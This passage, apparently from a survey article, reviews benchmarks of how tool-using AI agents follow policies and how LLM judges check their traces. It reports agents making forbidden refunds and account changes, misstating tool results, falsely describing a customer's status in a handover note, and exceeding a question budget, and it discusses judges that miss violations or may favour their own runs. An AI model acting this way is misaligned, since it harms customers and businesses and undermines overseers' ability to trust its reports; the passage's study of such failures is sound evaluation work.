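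We can't tell how much the compliance reward contributed to the agent's accuracy, because it made up only half of the total reward. A quarter was for correct answers, and another quarter was for similarity to the reference trace. To find out, we would need to compare the agent with a second model trained on correct answers alone.

Compliance and accuracy are also likely to be linked on this benchmark, because the model gets the right answer by carrying out the procedure. Before training, it made about 50 tool calls per task, often cycling through tools without making progress. Afterwards it made about nine. That looks more like learning to carry out a procedure than learning to respect a limit. A rule that doesn't affect the final answer, such as asking for confirmation, would better test whether rewarding compliance lowers accuracy.

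### Checks generated from a manual

Writing rules by hand takes time, especially for a long manual. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. A language model reads part of a manual and writes a task, along with checks on which calls the agent must make, in what order, and which it must not make. In one example, an employee requests a monitor that is in stock, so the agent must check the inventory and assign someone to collect the monitor, and must not place a purchase order.

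Since the model could misread the manual, it also writes a separate formal description of the same rules. A logic solver then looks for traces that satisfy the checks but violate the description, or the reverse. Each such trace points to a mistake in one of the two, which the model tries to fix. Of 703 candidate tasks, 285 passed this process and a final inspection by the researchers. These tasks may well favour rules that are clear and easy to formalize, because the researchers dropped unresolved cases instead of repairing them by hand.

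Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on every task and classified all 10,895 failed checks. The agents mostly broke rules by leaving something out rather than by doing something forbidden. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent hadn't made a required call, or hadn't made the call that a rule about the order of calls refers to. For instance, if a rule requires an inventory check before a purchase order, an agent that never checks the inventory fails it.

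One missing call can fail several checks at once, which inflates the 76% figure for missing calls. A required call also counts as missing if the agent made it with the wrong arguments, so an agent that looked up M3TR8D instead of K7QX2M would get the same label as one that looked up nothing. The figure therefore includes some failures of tool use and probably many of procedural reasoning.

Weaker models also tended to change records before reading any. Qwen3.6, which had the best results on both the airline and retail tasks, never did this on either. This finding is useful because an operator can watch for the behavior without knowing the details of the policy.

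Three of MANTRA's six domains use the policies and tools from τ²-bench, and all the models found these harder than the other three. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the tools, which are fewer but more complex, and note that the manuals are shorter. Their own figures only partly support the second point:

| Domain | Words in manual | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 566 | 20 |
| Video-game doctor | 1,338 | 23 |
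| Cabin safety | 16,644 | 148 |
| τ²-bench retail | 1,158 | 16 |
| τ²-bench airline | 1,313 | 14 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 3,715 | 13 |

The operations manual is the shortest, and the telecom manual is longer than two of the three from outside τ²-bench. But the cabin-safety manual is by far the longest and wasn't the hardest, so manual length can't be the main source of difficulty. If the main source is complex tools, a low compliance score on the τ²-bench domains partly reflects poor tool use.

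### Many constraints at once

MANTRA's checks come from real or realistic manuals. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, instead take 200 existing tool-use tasks and add constraints to them. There are 12 types in four groups, and a task has seven types on average:

| Group | Limits on | Ability it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Rounds of interaction, total tool calls, calls to a particular tool | Adherence and efficient planning |
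| Behaviour | Order of calls, calls that must go together, number of simultaneous calls | Adherence and procedural reasoning |
| Toolset | Available tools and parameters, required parameters, data types | Tool use |
| Response | Length, format, required content | Adherence |

A language model added the constraints and wrote code to check them, and graduate students reviewed both. After each step, this code reports any violation to the agent and lets it try again. The solve rate is the share of runs in which the agent answered every part of the question and either kept each constraint or corrected its violation. The perfect solve rate counts only the runs with no violations.

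None of the nine models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had a perfect solve rate above 20%. GPT-5.2 came closest, with 18.2%.

This result is less damning than it seems, because a run counts only if it succeeds at everything. The underlying tasks are hard, and Ye and colleagues don't report how the same models do on them without the added constraints. Every task also includes toolset constraints, so an agent that enters a number as text fails the strict test even if it meets every other constraint.

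The violation rates are more direct evidence of adherence. Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of its runs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. Violations were most common in the resource and response groups and less common in the toolset group, so tool use doesn't account for most of them. But it may contribute to the resource violations, since an agent that has to redo an incorrect call uses up its allowance faster. Ye and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because it rewards models for eventually finishing a task by trial and error.

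The models also rank differently on the two solve rates. With their reasoning modes on, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.2% of tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 24.5%, but only 14.8% of Claude's runs were perfect, compared with 18.2% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints, while Claude was better at correcting itself after a warning. A corrected violation does no harm when the constraint is a limit on the length of a reply, but a warning comes too late to stop a refund that has already been paid on M3TR8D.

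## Runs that succeed while breaking the rules

A rule-breaking success is a run that passes the benchmark's success test even though the agent broke a rule, for example by issuing a refund on K7QX2M without the customer's confirmation. To count such runs, a tester has to check the traces of successful runs for violations. The count depends heavily on which rules the tester includes and how good the checker is.

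### Six checks on every run

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did this for GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Each model attempted every task four times. GPT-5 also served as the LLM judge. It received the policy, information from the answer key and the full transcript, and scored each run 1 or 0 on six checks:

- policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the policy
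- policy faithfulness: what it told the customer about the policy was true
- execution consistency: its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls
- data faithfulness: the prices, times and other details it gave matched what the tools returned
- intent adherence: it respected the customer's stated wishes
- question fulfilment: it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't

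A run's gated score is the benchmark's own result, U, multiplied by all six:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single failed check reduces the score to 0. This table shows success rates before and after gating, and the share of successes that failed at least one check:

| Model | Retail | Successes lost | Airline | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
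| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 60% → 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 56% | 48% → 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 76% | 40% → 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral has a higher success rate than Kimi before gating but a lower one afterwards. A company choosing between them by the usual, ungated success rate would pick Mistral, even though it breaks more rules.

Gating also changes the results for repeated runs. GPT-5 completed 87% of retail tasks without a violation in at least one of four runs, but only 24% in all four. It seems able to do most of these tasks properly, but it doesn't do so consistently.

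### How many of these runs broke a rule

The six checks cover more than constraint adherence. In one airline run, Kimi moved a customer to the correct flights but said that one left at 5 pm, when the tool had returned 11 pm. The run passed because the database was correct, but the customer could have spent six hours waiting at the airport. Misreporting a tool's result is a tool-use error. Kimi also changed the payment method without asking, which violated the policy.

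Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and sorted the errors by type. Actions that broke the policy appear in 13 of GPT-5's flagged runs, 14 of Kimi's and 23 of Mistral's, or about 11%, 15% and 29% of each model's successes in 200 airline runs. The shares that failed at least one of the six checks are 27%, 38% and 78%. In most of the rule-breaking successes in the headline figure, therefore, the agent said something false or ignored the customer's wishes but did nothing forbidden.

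A run can pass even when the agent makes a false statement that could do serious damage. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The run passed because the answer key required only the lookup and an unchanged database. A colleague who trusted the note could have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

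Other cases are partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In one, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. GPT-5 refused, then offered a new booking. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the booking. The run passed because the database hadn't changed, and it would have failed if the agent had made the booking.

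*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues that used a narrower definition. The study found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed τ²-bench's airline database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. These figures are shares of calls rather than runs, but they suggest that forbidden actions are much less common than the 78% figure might imply.

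### Whether the violations fall in the same runs

If the benchmark's test and the six checks were statistically independent, the gated success rate would equal the product of the seven separate rates. For GPT-5 in retail, this product is

0.79 × 0.91 × 0.83 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.55

The products in this table come from multiplying the paper's published rates, which have only two decimal places. The products themselves aren't in the paper. The last column gives the smallest of the seven rates, which is the highest the gated rate could be.

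| Domain and model | Product | Actual gated rate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Retail, Kimi | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Retail, Mistral | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Airline, Mistral | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The actual rate is about equal to the product in one case and above it in the other five, so faults tend to cluster in the same runs. Possible explanations include that a run with one violation is more likely to contain another, and that successful runs contain fewer violations than failed ones. The published rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they combine successful and failed runs.

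Some of the clustering may also come from the method. An agent that makes up a rule may state it to the customer and then act on it, so one mistake fails two checks. The judge also had information from the answer key, which could have made it stricter with runs that had gone wrong.

Even so, the clustering is weak. Mistral's gated rate on the airline tasks is 9%, much closer to the 2% expected if the checks were independent than to the maximum of 36%. Different checks mostly fail different runs, so no single check could replace the other five.

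### Trivial and serious violations

A run that misquotes a baggage allowance gets the same gated score, zero, as a run that issues a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a program that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and LLM judges to check traces against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got a perfect score from τ²-bench on 58 of 140 traces, but AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those 58 (83%).

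Many of these violations were probably harmless. The instructions forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule 449 times, 62% of the 723 violations that AgentPex recorded for it. Only 12 of its 140 traces never broke the rule, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect-scoring traces did. If this rule were excluded, the 83% figure could be far lower.

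OpenAI's o4-mini never broke the message rule, but it made seven account changes without first verifying the customer's identity, which neither of the other two models tested did. A simple count of violations would favour o4-mini, even though an airline would presumably prefer 449 messages that break the rule to seven account changes for people who might be impostors.

AgentPex gives some kinds of rule more weight than others, but its extracted rules can overlap, so one mistake may count twice. Sharma and colleagues also warn that developers who get an alert for every minor deviation may miss the important ones because of alert fatigue.

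### Newer models on everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), first released in November, shows that current models still have this problem. It gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges, in folders of messy and sometimes outdated files. Most tasks have both correctness and safety criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. The main score is therefore gated, but the results also show how many runs would have passed on correctness alone.

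In the November release, 2,589 of the 26,151 otherwise correct runs, or 9.9%, failed a safety criterion, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). The December version has 19 models instead of 12, and the figure is 4,560 of 40,871, or 11.2%. These are some of the December results:

| Model | Runs that passed everything | Correct runs that failed a safety criterion |
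|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 6.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 23.0% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro passes fewer runs than Claude Opus 5.5, but when its work is correct, it is half as likely to fail a safety criterion.

"Safety" has a broad meaning here. One criterion prohibits the agent from recommending a duplicate or inflated freight payment, and 340 of 846 runs failed it. Another requires a plan for the user's day to cover a child's school pickup, and 646 of 846 runs failed that. An agent can fail the pickup criterion by not mentioning the pickup, which looks more like a gap in procedural reasoning than a broken prohibition. Koc and colleagues say they have no principled way to measure the harm a failure would cause.

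The 11.2% figure is also uncertain because an LLM judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the 100 tasks. Human reviewers checked a sample of its decisions on safety criteria and confirmed only 10 of its 17 fails, so many of the reported violations may be false alarms, although 17 is a small sample. The reviewers also disagreed with 3 of its 84 passes. The graded tasks have about four safety criteria each, so even if the judge rarely misses a violation on any one criterion, it could still miss violations in quite a few runs.

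### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

All these counts depend mainly on LLM judges, and Im tested how well such judges work. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini made 2,160 runs on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 mini then judged each conversation twice, without access to the policy or the answer key. Companies often use judges this way on live conversations, which have no answer key.

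The judge's two verdicts agreed with each other 98.2% of the time, but its overall verdict matched τ²-bench's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. A judge that passed every run would have matched it on 53.4%, because τ²-bench passed 1,153 of the 2,160 runs. The actual judge passed almost every run, including 929 of the 1,007 that τ²-bench failed.

Consistency is poor evidence of accuracy. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports that two different judges agreed on about 99% of decisions, and treats this as a sign of consistency rather than proof that either was right.

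When a judge disagrees with τ²-bench, sometimes the benchmark is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which a customer asked for the total cost of two remaining flights, priced at $402 and $306. The agent correctly answered $708, but τ²-bench failed it because the answer key required the text "1628".

Im therefore had two people label 120 of the 2,160 runs without seeing the answer key or any automatic verdict. They judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database in 53 runs. In 11 of these, it made a forbidden write, meaning it changed the database when it should have left it alone. The annotators found no fault in 55 runs.

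Im compared the judges with a very simple rule that needs no language model. For each task, the rule takes from the answer key only whether the agent should change the database at all, and it fails a run if the agent did the opposite. These are the results when the judges could read the whole conversation:

| Checker | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Faultless runs failed (of 55) |
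|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

In the main experiment, where long conversations were shortened, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes.

The simple rule caught all 11, but this was almost guaranteed because Im defined a forbidden write partly as a change that the answer key doesn't expect. Its 24 out of 53 is more informative. In most of the runs it missed, the task required some change to the database and the agent made the wrong one, or made it at the wrong time. The rule would pass all three failed refund runs in the airline example, since that task requires one refund and each agent paid at least one. It would catch the refund on M3TR8D only if the customer had asked about nothing else.

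GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better judge than GPT-4.1 mini, but when Im gave it the policy, it failed 40 of the 55 faultless runs. These may not all be errors, because the annotators had agreed to call a run compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected missteps. A judge that applied the policy to every step would fail some of the runs they passed.

People also find compliance hard to judge. The two annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of runs, even after meeting to align their criteria. The judges, the simple rule and τ²-bench's scoring each matched the annotators' final labels less often than calling every run compliant would have.

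### What 94% precision leaves out

Cao and colleagues' manual review confirmed violations in 94% to 95% of the airline successes that their judge had flagged. By this figure, the judge seems far more accurate, but the figure measures only precision, the share of flagged runs that really contain a violation. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all violations that the judge finds.

GPT-5 had about 120 airline successes. The judge flagged 32 for rule violations, and the review confirmed 30. The review didn't cover the other 88. If ten of those also contained violations, the judge's precision would still be 94%, but the share of successes that broke rules would rise from 25% to 33%.

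High precision can go with very low recall. GPT-4.1 mini marked only one of the 55 faultless runs in Im's sample as a failure, but it caught just six of the 53 wrong decisions.

Im's results don't show that Cao and colleagues' judge missed as much, because the two judges had different tasks. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5, a stronger model, gave it the policy and part of the answer key, and had it assess six specific questions instead of giving one overall verdict. But GPT-5 also judged its own runs. If it was lenient towards them, it would have missed more of its own violations than of the other models', which would have exaggerated its lead. Reviewing only the flagged runs can't reveal this.

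Precision also depends on how common violations are. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) reports a judge that raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but with a sample of that size, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of an agent's runs contained a fault, nearly half of the runs it flagged would contain no fault. In Cao and colleagues' study, at least a quarter of each model's successes contained a violation, so false alarms made up a small share of the flags. With the same judge, that share would be larger for an agent that rarely broke rules.

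### Asking the judge a narrower question

A tester can measure recall by planting violations in the runs. Mohammadi (not the Mohammadi of the survey cited earlier) wrote a script that handles refund requests correctly, then changed one step at a time to make 300 faulty runs. In some, the script issues the refund without checking eligibility.

When Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model, judged runs from only the customer's request and the final reply, it couldn't detect a skipped check. It flagged runs with a skipped check exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, because the replies were identical. When given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, with no false alarms. Real traces are messier than these scripted ones, so it probably wouldn't score perfectly on them. The same judge also caught only 9 of 50 runs in which the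 agent added an invented promise to its reply.

Sometimes the judge detects a violation, but the scoring system doesn't count it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality check marked none of 100 conversations as failed, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge's written notes described a problem with the order confirmation or the shopping cart 114 times. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so the judge put 113 of them under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation failed didn't use those scores. Zhang and colleagues blame the form and the software more than the judge's ability to spot problems.

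Missing evidence can also produce false alarms. Im tested a checker that reviewed each database change before it happened. In one run, it rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The tool had returned the status, but the software cut the result off at 800 characters, just before the line that contained it.

A strong model judging against specific criteria can agree closely with people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched human judgments on about 96% of 941 decisions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests coding agents, also found strong agreement on narrow checks, such as checks on reading files. Agreement was weaker on whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, because the judge had to track every action across a long log.

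Code can take over the tracking from the judge for rules about the order or number of tool calls, as it does in AgentLTL. The judge can then focus on questions that code can't easily settle, such as whether "I suppose so" counts as an explicit yes to a refund.

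## Isolating a cause by changing one part of the task

A trace can record that an agent refunded M3TR8D without showing why. To look for the cause, a tester can use controlled variation, which means changing one feature of the task, holding the rest fixed and measuring the change in score. If success on the refund task rises from 40% to 60% when the prompt includes a correct plan, then having to work out the plan was lowering the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points. Amazon's researchers used this method when they added distractor tools to a procedure in SOP-Bench.

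The tester supplies one part of the task, such as the plan, and the agent does the rest, so the change in score reflects how much that part matters in practice. A component test would instead ask for the plan alone.

### Three kinds of help with the refund task

The tester removes the need for planning by adding a list of steps to the prompt, including one to check every booking. The tester removes the need for tool use by having software put the correct records for both bookings in the conversation and carry out any refund the agent requests in plain words.

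Removing the constraints is harder. If the tester deletes the eligibility rule from the policy, both refunds become correct and the answer key has to change. The task also gets shorter, because the agent no longer has to check either ticket. A better method is to keep the policy and make the software enforce it. The refund tool then rejects ineligible bookings and prompts the customer for confirmation. The correct final database stays the same, but the agent can't break either rule.

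Enforcement prevents violations, but it also hides some planning mistakes. An agent that never realized it should check M3TR8D will also pass, because the refund tool rejects its call.

### A worked example with eight versions

Each kind of help can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the task. The success rates below are invented and assume that an agent attempts each version 200 times. A run succeeds if the final database is correct and the customer said yes before the agent issued the refund.

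| | No plan, no enforcement | Plan supplied | Rules enforced | Plan and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent operates the tools | 40% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Tester handles the tools | 50% | 75% | 75% | 90% |

Four pairs of versions differ only in whether the agent has the plan. Supplying the plan raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, from 50% to 75%, from 60% to 70%, and from 75% to 90%, an average gain of 17.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives 17.5 points for enforcing the rules and 15 for handling the tools.

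An interaction occurs when the effect of one change depends on another. The plan adds 22.5 points on average without enforcement but only 12.5 with it, an interaction of −10 points. The effects of the plan and enforcement overlap because either one prevents a refund on a booking that the agent forgot to check.

The order of the changes therefore matters. If a tester supplies the plan first, then enforces the rules, then handles the tools, the gains are 20, 10 and 20 points, so planning seems to account for twice as many lost points as following rules. A tester who enforces the rules before supplying the plan gets the opposite result from the same agent. Averaging over all six orders avoids this problem and gives 17.5, 17.5 and 15 points, but it requires results for all eight versions.

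Some interactions appear when the tester compares gains in points but disappear when the tester compares ratios. Without enforcement, the plan adds 20 points when the agent operates the tools and 25 when the tester handles them, but it multiplies success by 1.5 in both cases. This is expected if success is a product of separate factors, because improving one factor adds more points when the others are high. The overlap between planning and enforcement remains when the tester compares ratios, since the plan multiplies success by 1.5 without enforcement and by at most 1.2 with it.

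### With and without a customer to guide

τ²-bench includes a partial version of this design. Barres and colleagues wrote 114 telecom tasks in which a customer's phone isn't working properly. In one, the phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can use the company's records, but only the simulated customer can operate the phone. The agent has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode and reseat the card.

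The researchers compared three conditions:

- Default: the agent guides the customer.
- No-User: the agent works alone from a written ticket and operates the phone itself.
- Oracle Plan: the agent guides the customer, but its prompt contains the correct sequence of tool calls for both of them.

In the default condition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of tasks and o4-mini on 42%. When working alone, they scored 18 and 25 percentage points higher. Both models were released in April 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

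Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of communicating and coordinating with a customer, but removing the customer also changes several other things. The agent gains the customer's 30 tools in addition to its own 13. The longer list of tools could make its job harder, while reading the phone's status directly, instead of relying on a customer's description, probably makes it easier. The ticket also states the problem and what would count as fixing it, which the agent would otherwise have to find out.

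Removing the simulated customer also removes its mistakes. Annotators found that these mistakes made the task impossible in 3 of 50 telecom conversations (6%). Such errors could account for up to about 6 points of the difference, though three cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Two more conditions would help separate these causes. In one, the agent would receive the ticket but still have to guide the customer. In the other, it would talk to the customer but operate the phone itself.

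The supplied plan raised both models' scores, and o4-mini gained more. Because the plan consists of actual tool calls, it also tells the agent which tools to use, so the gain reflects more than the difficulty of planning.

The experiment also showed that the effect of the policy document depended on the condition. The researchers wrote a second version with more detailed instructions for each type of problem. It slightly improved scores in the default condition and when the agent worked alone, but lowered them for both models in the Oracle Plan condition, where the agent already had the plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions confused agents that no longer needed them. A tester who tried the detailed policy only in the Oracle Plan condition would have concluded that it was harmful.

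The advantage of working alone shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. In the default condition, scores were close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions, so they had little room to fall further. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that guiding a customer gets easier as tasks get longer.

None of the three conditions isolates constraint adherence, because the telecom tasks use only outcome checks, such as whether the phone has service.

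### Longer chains of tool calls

Some benchmarks generate tasks with adjustable difficulty, so a tester can change one setting and leave the others alone. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) does this with FuncBenchGen, a program that invents functions with meaningless names like `func_yep`. Each function takes one or more numbers and returns another. The agent receives some starting values and has to find the value of a target variable. The graph of connections between functions is hidden, so the agent must match their type labels to work out which function's output feeds into which other function.

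GPT-5 succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that required five functions, 38.2% of those that required ten and 15.0% of those that required twenty. The tasks also differ in depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of functions that depend on each other. Each figure is an average over tasks of different depths, which range from 1 to 4 for the five-function tasks and go up to 19 for the twenty-function tasks.

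When the number of required functions was fixed at ten, GPT-5 scored nearly 90% at a depth of 1 but less than 30% at depths of 4 to 8. Much of the fall from 72.5% to 15.0% may therefore come from deeper chains rather than more calls.

Maekawa and colleagues also tested having the software repeat, after each call, every value the agent had found so far, including any wrong ones. This gave the agent no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The gain is a fairly direct measure of how much the need to keep track of intermediate results lowers GPT-5's success rate. The reminders made the conversation longer, so a shorter prompt can't explain the improvement. They did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.

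The errors also suggest that GPT-5's main problem was procedural reasoning. In 79.6% of its faulty calls, it tried to use a value it hadn't yet obtained, and in the rest it used an incorrect value. It never called a function that didn't exist or passed the wrong number of inputs.

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of real tools in a simulated escape room. In one task, the agent has to clean up a password, unzip a file with it, find the shortest route on a map in the file, and use the length of that route in later calculations. Some tools and items stay hidden until the agent solves an earlier step. Tasks have between 5 and 25 tools and items, which are called nodes.

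Humans solved 98.3% of tasks at the lowest level and 80.0% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the highest level, fell from 90.0% to 60.0%. I calculated the last two columns of this table myself. They show the success rate per node that would produce each score if every node had the same independent chance of causing the run to fail.

| | 5 nodes | 25 nodes | Per node, at 5 | Per node, at 25 |
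|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.3% | 80.0% | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 43.3% | 99.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 13.3% | 98.3% | 92.2% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that humans cope with added complexity much better than models do. That seems right for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made more errors per node on the longer tasks. But Claude's decline is what a constant error rate per node would produce. It lost more points than the humans did because it was less reliable on each node from the start.

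The gap at the top level is also uncertain. Humans solved 24 of the 30 tasks and Claude solved 18. With so few tasks and only one attempt at each, the difference could be due to chance.

Adding nodes also changes other features of the task. The minimum number of tool calls rises from about 9 at five nodes to 37 at twenty, there are more clues to read, and the limit on the agent's actions rises from 35 at five nodes to 200 at twenty-five. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of a longer and more complicated task, but doesn't show which of these features causes it.

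### Wrong options that look right

Distractor functions make a task harder without changing its solution. FuncBenchGen has connected distractors, which share variables with the functions the agent needs, and disconnected ones, which don't. Both kinds lengthen the list of functions, so comparing equal numbers of each shows how much the shared variables hurt performance, apart from the effect of the extra text.

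Connected distractors lowered most models' scores the most. GPT-5 scored higher with disconnected distractors than with none, and Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the distractors may have made it more careful. The difference could also be due to chance. On ten-function tasks with no distractors, GPT-5 succeeded in 13 of 45 runs (29%), below its 38% average across all settings.

*ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) controls the amount of text in a different way. The agent fills blank slots in a timetable, such as a week of courses, and has 25 options for each slot. One option is correct. Some break a limit on that slot, such as a maximum price of 460 for a course. Others are decoys, which satisfy the slot's own limits but break a limit on the whole timetable, such as the maximum total price. Each extra decoy replaces an option that was easier to reject, so the list stays the same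 length.

Yang and colleagues tested the two settings separately on three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With no decoys, the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the number of blanks. With 15 blanks, scores fell as the number of decoys increased. Each setting therefore had its intended effect.

The settings aren't quite orthogonal, although the paper describes them that way, because the number of decoys is a total for the whole timetable. Ten decoys all go into one slot if there is only one blank, but are spread more thinly if there are 21. A tester who adds blanks while holding the total fixed therefore makes the task longer and the average choice easier. Holding the number of decoys per slot fixed would solve this.

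ACE-Bench can also vary how reliable the tools are. In one experiment, the software rejected 10% or 30% of tool calls at random, and Qwen3.5 122B did worse at both rates than with reliable tools. The timetable and its solution stay the same, so this is a good way to measure how well an agent recovers from tool failures. Yang and colleagues also report that failures did more harm on harder tasks, which would be an interaction between tool reliability and task difficulty. But the experiment used only one task for each combination of blanks and decoys, so more runs are needed to test this finding.

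The limits in ACE-Bench don't test constraint adherence separately from reasoning. An agent gains nothing by breaking a limit, and if it does break one, it has got the puzzle wrong.

### Missing clues and limited questions

*ZebraArena* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes a limit that an agent might have reason to break. Its tasks are logic puzzles about a row of houses, in which clues such as "The Dragonfruit smoothie lover is Eric" determine who lives where. The researchers remove between one and six clues, and the agent can recover the missing information by asking a program yes-or-no questions.

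Removing more clues requires the agent to ask more questions and also leaves it with more possible solutions to consider, which changes the demands on both tool use and reasoning.

The researchers also restricted the type of question. Fact questions ask whether something belongs to a particular house, and relation questions ask, for example, whether Eric lives next to the dog owner. On medium-sized puzzles with four missing clues, Qwen3 235B solved 81.5% with fact questions alone and 35.8% with relation questions alone. GPT-5 solved nearly all of them with either type.

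Part of Qwen3's 46-point gap comes from tool use, because about a fifth of its relation questions were invalid, compared with almost none of its fact questions. Weaker reasoning may also contribute, since relation answers take more work to combine.

In another experiment, the prompt gave the agent a budget of questions, but the software didn't enforce it. For the same medium-sized puzzles with four missing clues, the generous budget was 19 questions for GPT-5, 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for Qwen3 235B.

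| Model | No budget | Budget of 4 | Generous budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% solved, 14.9 questions | 97.7%, 7.5 | 99.4%, 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9%, 7.2 | 12.1%, 3.4 | 67.6%, 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 71.7%, 8.9 | 16.2%, 4.1 | 78.0%, 9.2 |

With a budget of four questions, GPT-5 asked almost twice as many as allowed and solved nearly every puzzle. Gemini mostly kept to the limit, and its success rate fell sharply. Judged by success rate alone, Gemini looks far worse at working under a budget, even though it followed the budget more closely. A gated score that failed every run over budget would probably remove most of GPT-5's successes.

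Zhao and colleagues call four questions theoretically sufficient because there are four missing clues. But a yes-or-no answer often contains less information than a clue. If a missing clue leaves three possible solutions, one answer can't always identify the right one. Four questions are enough only if the agent happens to ask the right ones, so an agent that keeps to the limit would have to guess on many puzzles.

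However, the prompt described the budget as "a target", so it would be unfair to call GPT-5 disobedient. A better test of adherence would state a firm limit and set it high enough for a careful agent to solve every puzzle. GPT-5 may not have needed all the questions it asked without a budget. When it had a budget of 19, more than it had been using, it cut its questions from 14.9 to 8.5 and still solved almost every puzzle.

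### Prompt length, ceilings and cost

Supplying a plan or a tool result usually lengthens the prompt, which can affect an agent whatever the text contains. A tester can check for this by running a separate condition with an irrelevant passage of the same length. For the refund task, the passage could be a correct plan for tracing lost luggage. If success rises with the refund plan but not with the luggage plan, the refund plan's content explains the gain.

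A ceiling effect occurs when scores are too high to rise much further. In ZebraArena's detailed results, GPT-5 solved at least 93% of puzzles at every size and number of missing clues, so no form of help could raise its success rate by more than about 7 points. (The paper's abstract, however, gives a figure of 60% for hard puzzles.) The number of questions GPT-5 asked is more informative, because on large puzzles it rose from 3.4 with one missing clue to 26.6 with six.

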